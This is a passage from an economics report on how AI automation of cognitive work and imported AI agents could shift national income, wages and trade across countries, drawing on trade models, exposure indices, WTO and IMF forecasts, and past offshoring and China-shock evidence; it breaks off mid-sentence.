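The loss is also limited. In his example, the United States ends up no worse off than if it had never traded. An offshoring hub could likewise lose what it gained from exporting services, but no more than that once its workers found other jobs. For a small country with few other exports, that loss could still be a large part of its income.

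### The case against Samuelson's pessimism

Bhagwati and colleagues accept that, in theory, progress abroad can hurt a country. They point out that the economist Harry Johnson had already shown this in 1955, when Europeans worried about American growth. Americans later had similar worries about Japan. But Bhagwati and colleagues think such a loss is unlikely in practice, and they separate two changes that the debate had mixed up.

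Cheap cognitive work can make a service tradable for the first time. In one simple model, firms become able to hire workers abroad over the internet for less than they pay at home. National income rises, but wages at home fall, and the owners of capital gain more than the country as a whole. In another model, a country starts importing a service that it used to produce only for itself. The service becomes cheaper, the people who used to provide it move into industries where pay has not changed, and both workers and owners of capital gain.

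The other change is that foreigners become more skilled, which is what Samuelson had in mind. Bhagwati and colleagues give three reasons for optimism about the United States in this case. They expected India and China to improve mainly at the simple services that America already imported. They thought it would take decades to train the 300 million skilled workers whom the head of Intel had warned about. And once India and China caught up, they expected rich countries to trade different varieties of similar services with them, as rich countries already do with each other.

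These are good arguments about American trade in 2004, but they are much less reassuring for an offshoring hub in 2026. Many hubs export simple services, so progress in those services hurts them. The spread of AI doesn't depend on a country building schools, and a company can run many copies of a system as soon as it has trained one. The argument about varieties is the most useful of the three for a hub, because the hub's firms could specialise in work that AI does differently or badly, although this would become harder as AI improved.

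*The Global Welfare Impact of China* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) is the most direct test of Samuelson's argument. It models 75 countries and 19 manufacturing industries, and compares two ways China's productivity could grow by the same average amount. When all Chinese industries improve equally, the other 74 countries gain an average of 0.01% in real consumption. When China's weakest industries catch up with the rest, which Samuelson's argument suggests would be worse for countries like the United States, the average gain is 0.42%.

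The result differs from Samuelson's because his model has only two countries. With many countries, whether China becomes more like the average of all the suppliers a country could buy from matters more than whether it becomes more like the United States. China was already good at making clothes, as were many other countries. It was weaker in products such as office and computing machinery, and its progress in these helped almost everyone because few countries made them well. Skilled cognitive work is also scarce in much of the world, so most countries would probably gain from AI that made it plentiful.

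Some countries still lose when a newcomer sells the same things as they do. Di Giovanni and colleagues also estimated that, compared with a world in which China did not trade, trade with China raised real consumption by 0.13% on average but left nine of the 75 countries worse off. Honduras (0.27%) and El Salvador (0.21%) lost the most. An earlier draft (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2011) noted that many countries producing textiles and clothing lost. These losses are small, but the model covers trade in goods and allows wages to adjust, so it does not show what would happen to a country whose call-centre workers could not find other work.

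## Who keeps the savings when a country imports its AI?

Most countries will buy their AI from foreign companies, so part of what they save on labour will become income in the few places that sell AI.

Suppose an accounting firm with local customers takes in $1 million a year and spends $600,000 of it on staff. It gives half of the staff's work, which used to cost $300,000 in wages, to a foreign AI agent that costs its supplier $20,000 a year to run. This saves $280,000 a year. If the firm and the supplier split the saving equally, the firm pays $160,000 for the agent and saves $140,000.

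The firm now serves the same clients with half the paid hours. Whether the country gains depends on what happens to the former staff. If they find equally well-paid work, the country is $140,000 better off. If they find no work, it is $160,000 worse off, because that much of their old wages now goes abroad. The country breaks even if they earn 53% of their old pay. The firm saves $140,000 in every case, so it has no reason to consider what happens to them.

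### A model of imported agents

*Burning the Bridge*, by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, extends this example to a whole economy with three kinds of activity. Tradable industries, including exporters, sell at world prices. Local services such as accounting sell only at home. Both can hand tasks to foreign AI agents. The third kind, which includes personal care, needs human workers. Workers move freely between the three. If AI reduces the demand for labour, wages fall until everyone has a job again or until wages reach a floor below which people would rather not work. At that floor, further automation can reduce total paid hours.

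Firms use an agent whenever it is cheaper than a person. They bargain with the supplier over the price, with s standing for the *supplier share*, the part of the cost saving that the supplier keeps:

Price of agent = s × cost of human work + (1 − s) × supplier's own cost

The country also has to earn enough abroad to pay for its agents. Let T be the output of the tradable industries, a the share of their revenue that they pay to foreign AI suppliers, and b the same share for local services. Residents spend a fraction t of their money on tradable products and a fraction n on local services. If E is national income, which residents spend in full, then the tradable industries' revenue after their own AI bill has to cover what residents buy from them (tE) and the AI bill of local services (bnE). Rearranging gives:

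E = (1 − a)T / (t + bn)

In Brazil's accounts, t is 0.364 and n is 0.354. Suppose income starts at 100 and nobody uses AI, so T is 36.4. Local services then begin to pay 10% of their revenue to foreign suppliers. The denominator rises to 0.399, and income falls to 91. To keep income at 100, the tradable industries would have to produce almost 10% more.

The fall in income is nearly three times as large as the AI bill, which is about 3.2. To pay a foreign supplier one more dollar, residents have to give up a dollar's worth of tradable products. They spend only 36 cents of each dollar on those products, so their total spending has to fall by $2.75. The rest of the drop is lost income for people who sell to other residents, such as hairdressers and carers.

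### Why exporters can afford dearer agents

In this model, when wages are at the floor, greater use of agents in local services lowers national income unless the tradable industries expand. But national income is measured at current prices, and cheap agents also let local firms produce more. Real GDP, or value added at constant prices, includes this extra output, so it can rise while national income falls.

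In the Brazilian version, further adoption in local services lowers value added at constant prices if the supplier share is above about 0.15, however little the agents cost to run. In tradable industries, the threshold is about 0.66. If running costs are close to zero, the supplier share is the agent's price as a fraction of the human cost. A local service firm would therefore have to pay less than about $15 for $100 worth of human work before its switch to agents raised value added, while an exporter would have to pay less than about $66.

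| Country | Threshold in local services | Threshold in tradable industries | Rise in tradable output when its tasks become 1% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.145 | 0.659 | 1.4% |
| Mexico | 0.174 | 0.451 | 0.26% |

The thresholds differ because exporters can sell more at the world price when their costs fall, and the extra sales bring in foreign money to pay for the agents. An accounting firm with local customers earns no foreign money. In the model, Mexico's exporters barely expand when their costs fall, so its threshold for tradable industries is lower than Brazil's.

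Consumption can rise while income falls because residents pay less for local services. Suppose Brazilian firms in both sectors handed half their tasks to agents. By the paper's formulas, tradable output would have to grow by 75% to keep national income steady, which would happen only if agents cost less than about 45% of what people cost. But residents could buy as much as before if agents cost about 51%, because cheaper local services would make up for an 8% fall in national income. If agents become cheaper only for tasks that local services have already handed over, consumption rises with no loss of income or paid hours.

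### What comes from data and what does not

Levy Yeyati took the shares of spending and income from the two countries' accounts for 2014, before generative AI. These accounts do not show how many tasks firms delegate, what agents cost to run or how much of the saving suppliers keep, so the paper uses a range of values for each. The figure of 0.15 is therefore the point where losses would begin, not an estimate of what suppliers take. With other ways of classifying industries and measuring labour income, the threshold for local services ranges from about 0.14 to 0.30 across the two countries.

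Mexico's weak export response is also uncertain, because the paper treats nearly 80% of the income in tradable industries as payment for things that cannot expand, such as land and existing factories, even though some of it is ordinary profit. When the paper instead uses estimates of how US manufacturers increase supply, Mexico gains in many more cases.

Of the model's assumptions, the wage floor matters most. If everyone can find a job at some lower wage, a switch to cheaper agents raises value added at constant prices, and the thresholds no longer apply. The floor also seems too rigid for a country with its own currency. If the Brazilian real fell against the dollar, wages would fall in dollars and exporters could hire more people. The model rules this out because it fixes the floor in terms of tradable goods. The losses in the model are therefore more plausible for a country that uses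 the dollar, or for the first few years after a wave of layoffs, than for Brazil in the long run.

In this model, a fall in export prices does extra damage to offshoring hubs. When wages are at the floor and the model uses Brazil's shares, a 1% fall in export prices lowers national income by about 2.4%, because exporters earn less per unit and also produce less, and their former workers spend less at home.

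### Market power and informal work

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, show how a country can lose even if everyone keeps a job. In their model, a foreign monopolist supplies the AI and can charge a *usage fee* for each unit of work and an *access fee* for each firm. The usage fee raises firms' production costs. The access fee reduces the number of firms that can survive. If it equals a firm's other fixed costs, the market supports half as many firms at the same national income, so customers have less choice. Both fees also take money out of the country.

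Unskilled workers can suffer what the paper calls a "double harm". When firms adopt AI, the workers they no longer need crowd into other jobs, and unskilled wages fall. If the AI supplier then raises its fees, consumer prices rise too. A small fee increase brings back no jobs, because firms in the paper's model either use AI for the whole task or don't use it at all. In standard trade models, by contrast, a more expensive machine helps the workers it replaced because firms rehire some of them.

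Falling wages limit what the supplier can charge. Once most firms have adopted AI, the people they laid off will work for less, and a firm that kept human staff could hire them. The supplier has to keep its fees low enough that using AI is more profitable than hiring these workers. A monopolist will usually charge as much as this limit allows, and if a regulator caps one of its two fees, it will raise the other. This is useful to regulators, but the paper has no data on actual fees. It also leaves out exports, so it does not explain how the country earns the money to pay for its AI.

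*Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, by Gabriel Montes-Rojas and two co-authors, reaches a more optimistic result. It models a typical Latin American economy in which half of all work is *informal*, meaning workers have no legal protection and pay no taxes. In the model, informal businesses use no AI and take in people who lose formal jobs. When the price of imported AI falls by 1%, formal employment shrinks very slightly and informal employment grows if the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers is 1.5. If the elasticity is 0.8, both grow.

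Cheaper AI also makes formal firms expand, so formal employment falls only when the elasticity is above about 1.35. The country's foreign debt falls whether or not formal employment does, because these firms earn more abroad than the AI costs. With less debt, the country pays foreign lenders a lower interest rate.

This seems to contradict *Burning the Bridge*, but the two papers assume AI is used in different parts of the economy. Montes-Rojas and his co-authors allow only formal firms in tradable industries to use it, where Levy Yeyati also finds a country can best afford it. In their model, an accounting firm with local customers could not import an AI agent. They also find that debt grows if managers adopt more AI and its price doesn't fall. So for a country with heavy debts, it matters a good deal whether exporters or local services adopt AI first.

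### Falling prices and rival suppliers

In the bargaining formula, cheaper computing helps the buyer only to the extent that the supplier passes on the saving, so the 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level AI does not by itself show that suppliers keep very little. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it, and the cost of running the agent falls from $20 to $1. With a supplier share of 0.5, the agent's price falls only from $60 to $50.50. With a share of 0.1, it falls from $28 to $10.90, which is below the roughly $15 that local services in Brazil would need.

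Actual prices have behaved more like the second case. A supplier that based its price on human wages would have had little reason to cut it by more than 99%. But these are list prices for a fixed amount of text from a model of fixed quality. Firms that want the newest agents pay more, and a long task can use a lot of text.

Competition probably explains much of the fall. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers offering the best available combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer typically keeps its place among them for only a few months. In Levy Yeyati's model, a supplier cannot charge more than its rival's price plus the cost of switching. If a rival would do the $100 task for $10 and switching costs another $2, the supplier can charge at most $12, whatever its bargaining power.

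Competition among developers may not be enough to keep prices low, however. Athey and Scott Morton point out that one bottleneck anywhere in the supply chain, such as Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips, can keep the final price high. Some suppliers may also not adapt their products for small countries, leaving firms there with less choice than firms in the United States.

Open-weight models put a further limit on prices. Their developers publish the *weights*, the numbers that a model needs to run, so anyone with enough computing power can use a copy. An accounting firm could rent a local data centre to run one. It would then pay no fee to a foreign AI company, although the data centre would still need imported chips. (Countries with cheap energy are in the best position to host such data centres.)

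Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites an estimate by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that China was about six months behind the United States in January 2026. That gap hardly matters for payroll processing, but it matters more for difficult projects, where the best agents have been improving very quickly. Suppliers therefore probably have the most power over prices for work that AI has only recently become able to do, and lose much of that power once rivals catch up.

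Even under perfect competition, with a supplier share of zero, local services would pay foreign suppliers the cost of running the agents, and national income would still fall if wages were at the floor. But consumption would rise if the agents were cheap enough.

### When a country can no longer do the work itself

A firm's bargaining position depends on what it would cost to go back to human staff. If few people train as bookkeepers because agents do the work, those who remain may become less productive or harder to find. Suppose this raises the cost of having a person do a task from $100 to $150. With a supplier share of 0.5 and a running cost of $2, the agent's price rises from $51 to $76 when the contract is renewed, even though the agent is no better and no more expensive to run.

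No single firm can prevent this, because its own hiring barely affects how many bookkeepers the country has, so firms may replace their staff even if they foresee the price rise. But losing bookkeepers raises the price only if the cost of hiring them was what kept it down. If a rival supplier would do the task for $12, their loss doesn't affect the price. Having fewer bookkeepers could still matter a great deal if the country lost access to foreign AI altogether.

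### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company complied by switching both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

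The United States had long restricted exports of advanced chips, but according to Lawfare this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

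An 18-day interruption can be expensive for a firm that has laid off its staff. If the accounting firm from the start of this section had to close for that long, it would lose about $49,000 in revenue, roughly a third of what it saves in a year by using the agent. But few customers would have had to close in June, because Anthropic's other models and those of other companies kept working. Most customers lost only the advantage of the best model over the next best.

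A wider order would do much more damage, and there are signs that the June case was not isolated. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the United States now effectively has a licensing system for its most powerful models. Athey and Scott Morton had already warned that a hostile trading partner might gain control of a dominant supplier and use it for purposes other than profit.

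Foreign governments drew the same lesson. "It is never a good idea to have one option," said Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, two days after the order. The European Union had already started a programme that month to rely less on foreign technology. But a second American supplier offers little protection, because the same government could restrict both. An open-weight model is safer, because nobody abroad can switch off a copy already running on a local computer. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. He added that no other country, including China, comes close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips, so a country that switched to open-weight models could still lack the computing power to run them.

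## What do exposure measures and global forecasts say?

How much a country can save by using AI, and how much it pays foreign suppliers, depends partly on how much of its work AI can do. Economists estimate this as *exposure*, the share of a job's or a country's work that AI could in principle do or speed up. International organisations have also used exposure in models of the world economy to forecast which countries will gain most.

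### How to score a country

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, scored 141 countries. They gave each of 40 groups of occupations an exposure score between 0 and 1 and averaged the scores across each country's workers. If c is the number of people in an occupation and e is its score, the country's exposure is:

Σ(c × e) / Σc

Suppose 30% of a country's workers have office jobs with an exposure score of 0.5, and the other 70% have farm jobs with a score of 0.1. The country's average exposure is 0.15 + 0.07, or 0.22, which is about the same as India's.

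The occupation scores come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Its researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of tasks from Polish job descriptions. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model then scored the rest of the nearly 30,000 tasks. Murugan and colleagues must therefore assume that a programmer in Delhi does the same tasks as one in Warsaw. Two other sets of scores, built on American job descriptions, rank the countries almost identically, but they also assume that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country.

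Luxembourg has the highest exposure, at 0.37, largely because so many of its people work in finance and insurance. Burundi has the lowest, at 0.14, and even that seems too high. Subsistence farmers account for about 69% of it because they make up most of the workforce, though their scores are low. If their score were zero, Burundi's exposure would be about 0.04.

The share of workers in white-collar jobs (managers, professionals, technicians and clerks) explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries, while average income explains 77%. The first figure is unsurprising because white-collar occupations have high exposure scores, so a country with more white-collar workers almost has to have higher exposure.

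Murugan and colleagues also built a *cognitive-minus-physical score* from the O\*NET database. For each occupation, they averaged five ratings of cognitive content, such as reading comprehension and working with computers, and subtracted the average of five physical ratings, such as stamina and trunk strength. A country's score is the average across its workers, and it explains 97% of the variation in exposure. But they chose the ten ratings that had the strongest positive or negative correlations with the occupations' exposure, so a close fit was nearly guaranteed. The list of ratings is more informative than the 97%, because it shows that exposure rises with work on documents and screens and falls with physically demanding work. Exposure is therefore a reasonable guide to where cognitive-only automation would happen.

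Countries with higher exposure also use AI more. A country whose exposure is 0.10 higher uses Anthropic's Claude about 12 times as much per working-age person. By itself, exposure explains 77% of the variation in Claude use, 81% of the variation in a ranking of countries by ChatGPT use, and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's estimates of AI adoption. But exposure adds almost nothing to a prediction that already includes income and the white-collar share. The correlation may therefore only reflect that people in rich countries with many office workers use more AI.

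### Jobs and wages

White-collar work makes up 61% of jobs and 74% of wages in the United States, but only 14% of jobs and 30% of wages in India. These figures imply that white-collar workers earn about 1.8 times as much as other workers in the United States and about 2.7 times as much in India.

The share of wages matters more for national income than the share of jobs, because a country loses more income when a well-paid job disappears. If AI eliminated a tenth of white-collar jobs and nobody found other work, India would lose 1.4% of its jobs and 3% of its wages, while the United States would lose 6.1% and 7.4%. India's exposure is therefore less than a quarter of America's when measured by jobs, but about two-fifths when measured by wages.

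### Why poorer countries may see disruption before gains

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint ILO and World Bank study, used the same occupation scores for 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers. It tried to separate jobs that AI could replace from jobs that it could help with. If nearly all of an occupation's tasks have high scores, as in much clerical work, the occupation counts as at risk of automation. If the scores are lower on average and vary a lot, AI is more likely to take over some tasks and leave the rest to the worker. By this test, about 8% of jobs are at risk of automation, and AI could help with another 17%.

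The jobs at risk are mostly in rich countries, while the jobs that AI could help with are spread more evenly. Many workers in poor countries have no internet access, which weakens the advantage this seems to give those countries. In Mali, 12% of workers have exposed jobs, and a tenth of those workers are online. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. Across the 49 countries with suitable data, AI could help with 442 million jobs, but 67 million of the people in those jobs are offline.

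Even in poor countries, people whose jobs are at risk of automation are more likely than other workers to be online. In low-income countries, 72% of graduates with such jobs have internet access. An office clerk in Bamako could therefore lose work to AI before a shop assistant there can benefit from it.

Less than 3% of workers in low-income countries have jobs at risk, but these are often among the better jobs available. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which poor countries never develop the office jobs that helped women and young people in rich countries get good work.

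The argument is plausible, but the evidence for the timing is indirect. The study measures which jobs AI could affect, not what has happened to them. Its internet data mostly describe households and personal use, so they do not show whether employers are connected. Because 85% of the workers whom AI could help already had internet access, the argument is strongest for the poorest countries.

Gmyrek and colleagues also found that people in poorer countries do less analytical work than people with the same job title in richer ones. Adjusting exposure for this difference in 46 countries lowered the rankings of Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka and raised those of Japan and Singapore.

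*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) reached a similar result by another method. It used a language model to assess whether firms in each of 124 countries could feasibly automate 18,797 tasks, using robots and ordinary software as well as AI. In low-income countries, 43% of the tasks counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income countries. In 11 of 12 countries, the local scores predicted firms' level of technology better than fixed scores did. Standard exposure scores therefore probably exaggerate how much AI can replace or help workers in poor countries today.

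### Why exposure does not identify the losers

The table gives Murugan and colleagues' scores for some of the countries that represent the types of economy described earlier.

| Country | Important source of foreign income | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Finance and other services | 0.37 |
| Germany | Machinery and other factory goods | 0.33 |
| United Kingdom | Finance and professional services | 0.33 |
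| Chile | Copper | 0.28 |
| Philippines | Call centres, electronics, remittances | 0.25 |
| Nepal | Remittances | 0.23 |
| Vietnam | Phones, shoes | 0.23 |
| India | Software and back-office work | 0.22 |
| Ethiopia | Crops | 0.18 |

India sells software and office services to the whole world, yet its exposure is slightly lower than Vietnam's. The scores depend on what all workers do, and India has far more farmers than programmers with foreign clients. Germany and the United Kingdom have almost the same score, although Germany is better known for its factories. (Murugan and colleagues also calculate exposure through remittances, which raises the scores of most countries that depend on them.)

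A bookkeeper adds the same amount to a country's exposure whether her clients are local shops or American banks, but the effect on national income can be very different. Suppose office work produces 10% of GDP in two countries, one of which sells it all at home and the other all abroad. AI then halves both the price of office work and the labour needed to do it. If the displaced workers find equally valuable jobs, the country that sells at home gains 5% of GDP and the exporter breaks even, because its foreign customers benefit from the lower price. If those workers find no jobs, the country that sells at home breaks even and the exporter loses 5%.

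Exposure measures also count jobs that AI would improve together with jobs that it would eliminate. Studies that try to separate the two have reached conflicting results. Gmyrek and colleagues found that AI could help with about twice as many jobs as it puts at risk. Garg and colleagues found more tasks in every country where automation would mainly replace people than tasks where it would mainly help them, and about half of all exposed tasks could go either way. The studies cover different technologies, and the first classifies jobs while the second classifies tasks, but it is still hard to have much confidence in either split.

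Estimates of how many jobs are exposed differ too, mostly because researchers use different cutoffs for exposure. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts the share at about 60% in advanced economies and 40% worldwide. Gmyrek and colleagues put it at about 32% in high-income countries. Georgieva wrote in October 2026 that AI had so far had no apparent impact on the job market, but she also cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific in which employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10% in highly exposed occupations.

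### The WTO's simulations

To forecast gains and losses, economists also have to account for prices, trade and movement between jobs. The World Trade Organization (WTO) did this with a model of the world economy in its *World Trade Report 2025*. In the model, AI makes world trade 34–37% larger by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and world GDP 12–13% larger. The table shows the increase in real GDP for three of the model's scenarios.

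| Scenario | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital gaps persist | 8% | 11% | 14% |
| Poorer countries close half the gap in digital infrastructure and policy | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| They also partly catch up in productivity on tasks done with AI | 15% | 14% | 12% |

Besides better infrastructure, the first two rows differ in which workers AI helps most. The model assumes it is high-skilled workers when digital gaps persist and medium-skilled workers in the other two scenarios. Some of the improvement for poor countries may therefore come from a different kind of AI, which their governments cannot choose.

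In the WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026), about half of the modelled growth in trade comes from lower trading costs. The model cuts translation costs by 25.5% and logistics costs by 19.5%. Both figures come from a survey of what 158 businesses expected AI to save them, so they are closer to educated guesses than to measurements. The other half comes from higher productivity, especially in industries that trade a lot, and from growing demand for AI services, which are easy to sell across borders.

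The WTO's simulations include little automation. AI replaces about 3% of low-skilled workers' tasks and 7–9% of medium- and high-skilled workers' tasks, and AI services grow to about 2% of world output by 2040. If AI automated cognitive but not physical work, it would do most of the tasks that people can do remotely, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 34% of American tasks. That is at least 17% of all American tasks and a much larger share of office workers' tasks. The simulations therefore describe an early stage of this scenario.

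Real wages rise for every group of workers in the WTO's published scenarios, but more automation could reverse some of these gains. The WTO says that medium- and high-skilled workers would lose both jobs and pay if the AI sector grew beyond what the scenarios assume. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the simulations, adds that the effects on income distribution depend on how fast AI grows in the long run and how strongly the inputs to production complement one another.

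Even in the mild version, owners of capital gain far more than workers. Income from capital rises by 17–18%, compared with 6–7% for low-skilled workers and about 3% for medium- and high-skilled workers. These more skilled workers gain least because AI takes over more of their tasks, as expected if it mainly automates cognitive work.

The simulations are less useful for comparing types of economy. The published averages put the Philippines and Vietnam in the same income group, although the Philippines exports call-centre work and Vietnam exports factory goods. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) also reports wide differences among emerging economies. The WTO's figures measure real GDP, which leaves out losses from lower export prices.

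The WTO projects that if digital gaps persist, GDP would rise by 13.8% in countries that export AI services and by 10.7% in countries that import them. A fourth scenario, in which countries become better at producing their own AI services, adds very little to any country's GDP, because countries can import AI and the sector is small. For most countries, then, learning to use AI would matter more than learning to make it, at least while competition keeps the price of AI low.

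### The IMF's forecasts

IMF economists describe results from a similar model in a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. If AI raises productivity quickly, output after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States, 3.0–3.5% higher in emerging markets and 2.7% higher in low-income countries. World output is nearly 4% higher in that case, and 1.3% higher if productivity grows slowly.

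The United States gains most in this model because it has the highest exposure and is the best prepared to use AI. Exposure is an advantage here because AI can make exposed work more productive. That makes sense for a country that uses most of its cognitive work at home, but it could be misleading for one that sells much of it abroad.

The IMF economists' forecasts are lower than the WTO's, partly because they cover ten years instead of fifteen and partly because they assume less progress. Even in their faster case, world productivity rises by only 2.4% in ten years, or about 0.24% a year. The WTO starts from a US study with a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year. Georgieva's more recent figure is between the two. She wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would make the world economy about 5% larger.

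The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, has newer scenarios. *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026), a Chinese-language interview with the IMF's Deniz Igan, gives the main results. If AI delivers strong returns, world GDP is 0.6% above the IMF's baseline forecast by 2029 and almost 1% above it in the long run. If Asian hardware suppliers cannot keep up with demand, the gain by 2029 is only 0.2%. These gains are much smaller than the WTO's, but the baseline presumably already includes much of the current AI boom.

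In the worst scenario, AI fails to raise productivity as expected, American share prices fall by 20%, and world GDP is 1.1% below the baseline by 2028. The countries that have gained most from the boom lose the most, with GDP 1.8% below the baseline in the United States and 1.7% below it in the Asian economies at the centre of the AI supply chain.

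## What happened to countries in earlier waves of offshoring and automation?

Economists also made exposure estimates in the 2000s, when cheap telecommunications let companies send office work abroad, and enough time has passed to check them. There is evidence, too, from the rise of Chinese manufacturing and the spread of industrial robots. All three changed which work rich and poor countries did for each other, though the losses were sometimes much larger and sometimes much smaller than economists expected.

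### When office work could move abroad

Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, estimated that 22–29% of American jobs could move abroad within a decade or two. He ranked 817 occupations by whether the work had to be done at a particular place in the United States, and whether its quality would suffer if done from far away. Data entry scored 100 and medical transcription 95, while farmers and judges counted as safe. He scored them using his own judgement because more mechanical methods gave strange results. One, based on how geographically concentrated each occupation was, rated lawyers and judges 96% tradable and data-entry clerks 7%.

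Other researchers' estimates of the share of jobs that could move ranged from 11% to 38%. Blinder stressed that far fewer jobs would actually move, but many people read his figure as a forecast.

Twelve years later, *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared Blinder's scores with job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. Of the 26 occupations in the most offshorable group, 15 had added jobs and 11 had lost them, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). The net loss was under 200,000 jobs in ten years. In the occupations with high scores, the fastest growth had been in working from home.

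Ozimek wrote his report for Upwork, which makes money from remote work. His comparison also doesn't show that offshoring had no effect, because demand for software grew so quickly that the number of American programmers could have risen even while a lot of programming moved to India. But Blinder himself reached a similar conclusion. He and the economist Alan Krueger later surveyed workers and reported in a VoxEU column that offshorability had few statistically significant effects on pay or the risk of a layoff. In a 2019 remark reprinted by the magazine Governing, Blinder said he had "missed the boat" by assuming that lower wages would push work to India rather than South Dakota.

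Baldwin and Dingel (2021), in *Telemigration and development*, suggest that so much of the work stayed because jobs that people can do remotely depend more than other jobs on good English, persuasion and an understanding of how other people react. A public relations specialist in Hanoi may have the same qualifications as one in Seattle and still be a poor replacement. Different time zones and legal systems add to the difficulty.

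American office employment has weakened more recently. White-collar industries added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 but lost 191,000 a year in the three years to early 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Companies may be correcting for overhiring during the pandemic, and AI may also have contributed. The decline came much too late to be the wave of offshoring that people feared in 2007.

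### What happened to the workers who did face competition

In *Does Service Offshoring Lead to Job Losses?*, Amiti and Wei (2009) studied American manufacturers between 1992 and 2000. They had no data on which industries bought services abroad, so they assumed that every industry imported the same share of each service. In 2000, for example, business services made up 12% of the average manufacturer's inputs, and the United States imported 2.2% of its business services, so they counted about 0.3% of inputs as offshored business services.

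Amiti and Wei found that service offshoring reduced employment by about 0.4% across 450 narrowly defined industries, but the effect disappeared when they combined these into 96 broader ones. They attribute this to the flexibility of the American labour market, which allowed growth in closely related industries to make up for the losses. In an earlier paper, *Service Offshoring and Productivity* (2006), they estimated that service offshoring accounted for about a tenth of the growth in manufacturing workers' productivity over the same period. That seems like a lot for such a small share of inputs, but a positive effect is what one would expect if firms used cheap foreign services to become more efficient.

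Industry totals can hide what happens to individual workers. In *A sorted tale of globalization*, Liu and Trefler (2019) studied American white-collar workers between 1996 and 2007, as services from China and India began to compete with them. They matched types of imported service to occupations and used surveys of the same people taken a year apart.

Over ten years, rising service imports from the two countries raised the share of workers who switched to a lower-paying occupation from 21% to 28%. The share who switched to a higher-paying one also rose, from 17% to 23%. Unemployment among white-collar workers may have risen from 3.0% to 3.5%, though this estimate is imprecise. Average earnings fell by only 1%, but they fell by 15% for those who moved to a lower-paying occupation and by 47% for those who became unemployed. Service exports offset part of the effect on switching and unemployment.

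### How India and the Philippines built their industries

India's software companies began by sending programmers to work at clients' offices abroad. In the 1990s, satellite links and government technology parks let them do more of the work in India, and fear of the Year 2000 computer bug brought a rush of orders. The Philippines opened its telephone market to competition in the same decade and offered tax breaks to foreign firms' call centres. The call centres could hire graduates who spoke English and were familiar with American culture.

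Between 2005 and 2019, India's exports of "other business services", a category that includes much back-office and professional work, grew by 12% a year and reached $51 billion. Baldwin and Dingel estimate how many jobs such exports support by dividing their value by local wages. By this method, the roughly $11 billion of these services that the United States bought from India in 2019 paid for 2.38 million Indian jobs. The estimate is crude because it treats the whole payment as wages and leaves out computer services, which trade statistics record separately. Even so, that is only about 0.5% of India's labour force of roughly half a billion. They estimate that making communication easier, to an extent equivalent to moving India a quarter closer to the United States, would add only about 420,000 jobs.

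The outsourcing industries look larger when the count includes software and all foreign clients. In *Automation without Borders*, Betai and Chen (2026) put employment in India's IT and outsourcing industry at more than 4 million and its share of the world market at about 36%. In the Philippines, business process outsourcing employs 1.3 million people and produces 7–11% of GDP.

The same number of jobs can therefore matter little to the country that offshores them and a great deal to the country that receives them. In 2007, 1.3 million jobs would have been less than 1% of the US workforce. The Philippine industry's share of GDP is close to the share that cognitive exports have in the hypothetical offshoring hub, which stood to lose up to 4% of GDP. The mild effects on American workers don't show that a reversal would be equally mild for Filipinos.

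### The China shock in the United States

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. Economists call the effect on other countries the *China shock*. Many had expected it to be mild. They thought that if a furniture factory in North Carolina closed, its workers would find other jobs or move, and the loss would spread thinly across all workers with similar skills.

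Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, tested this by comparing 722 *commuting zones*, areas within which most people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to Chinese competition by adding up the following across industries:

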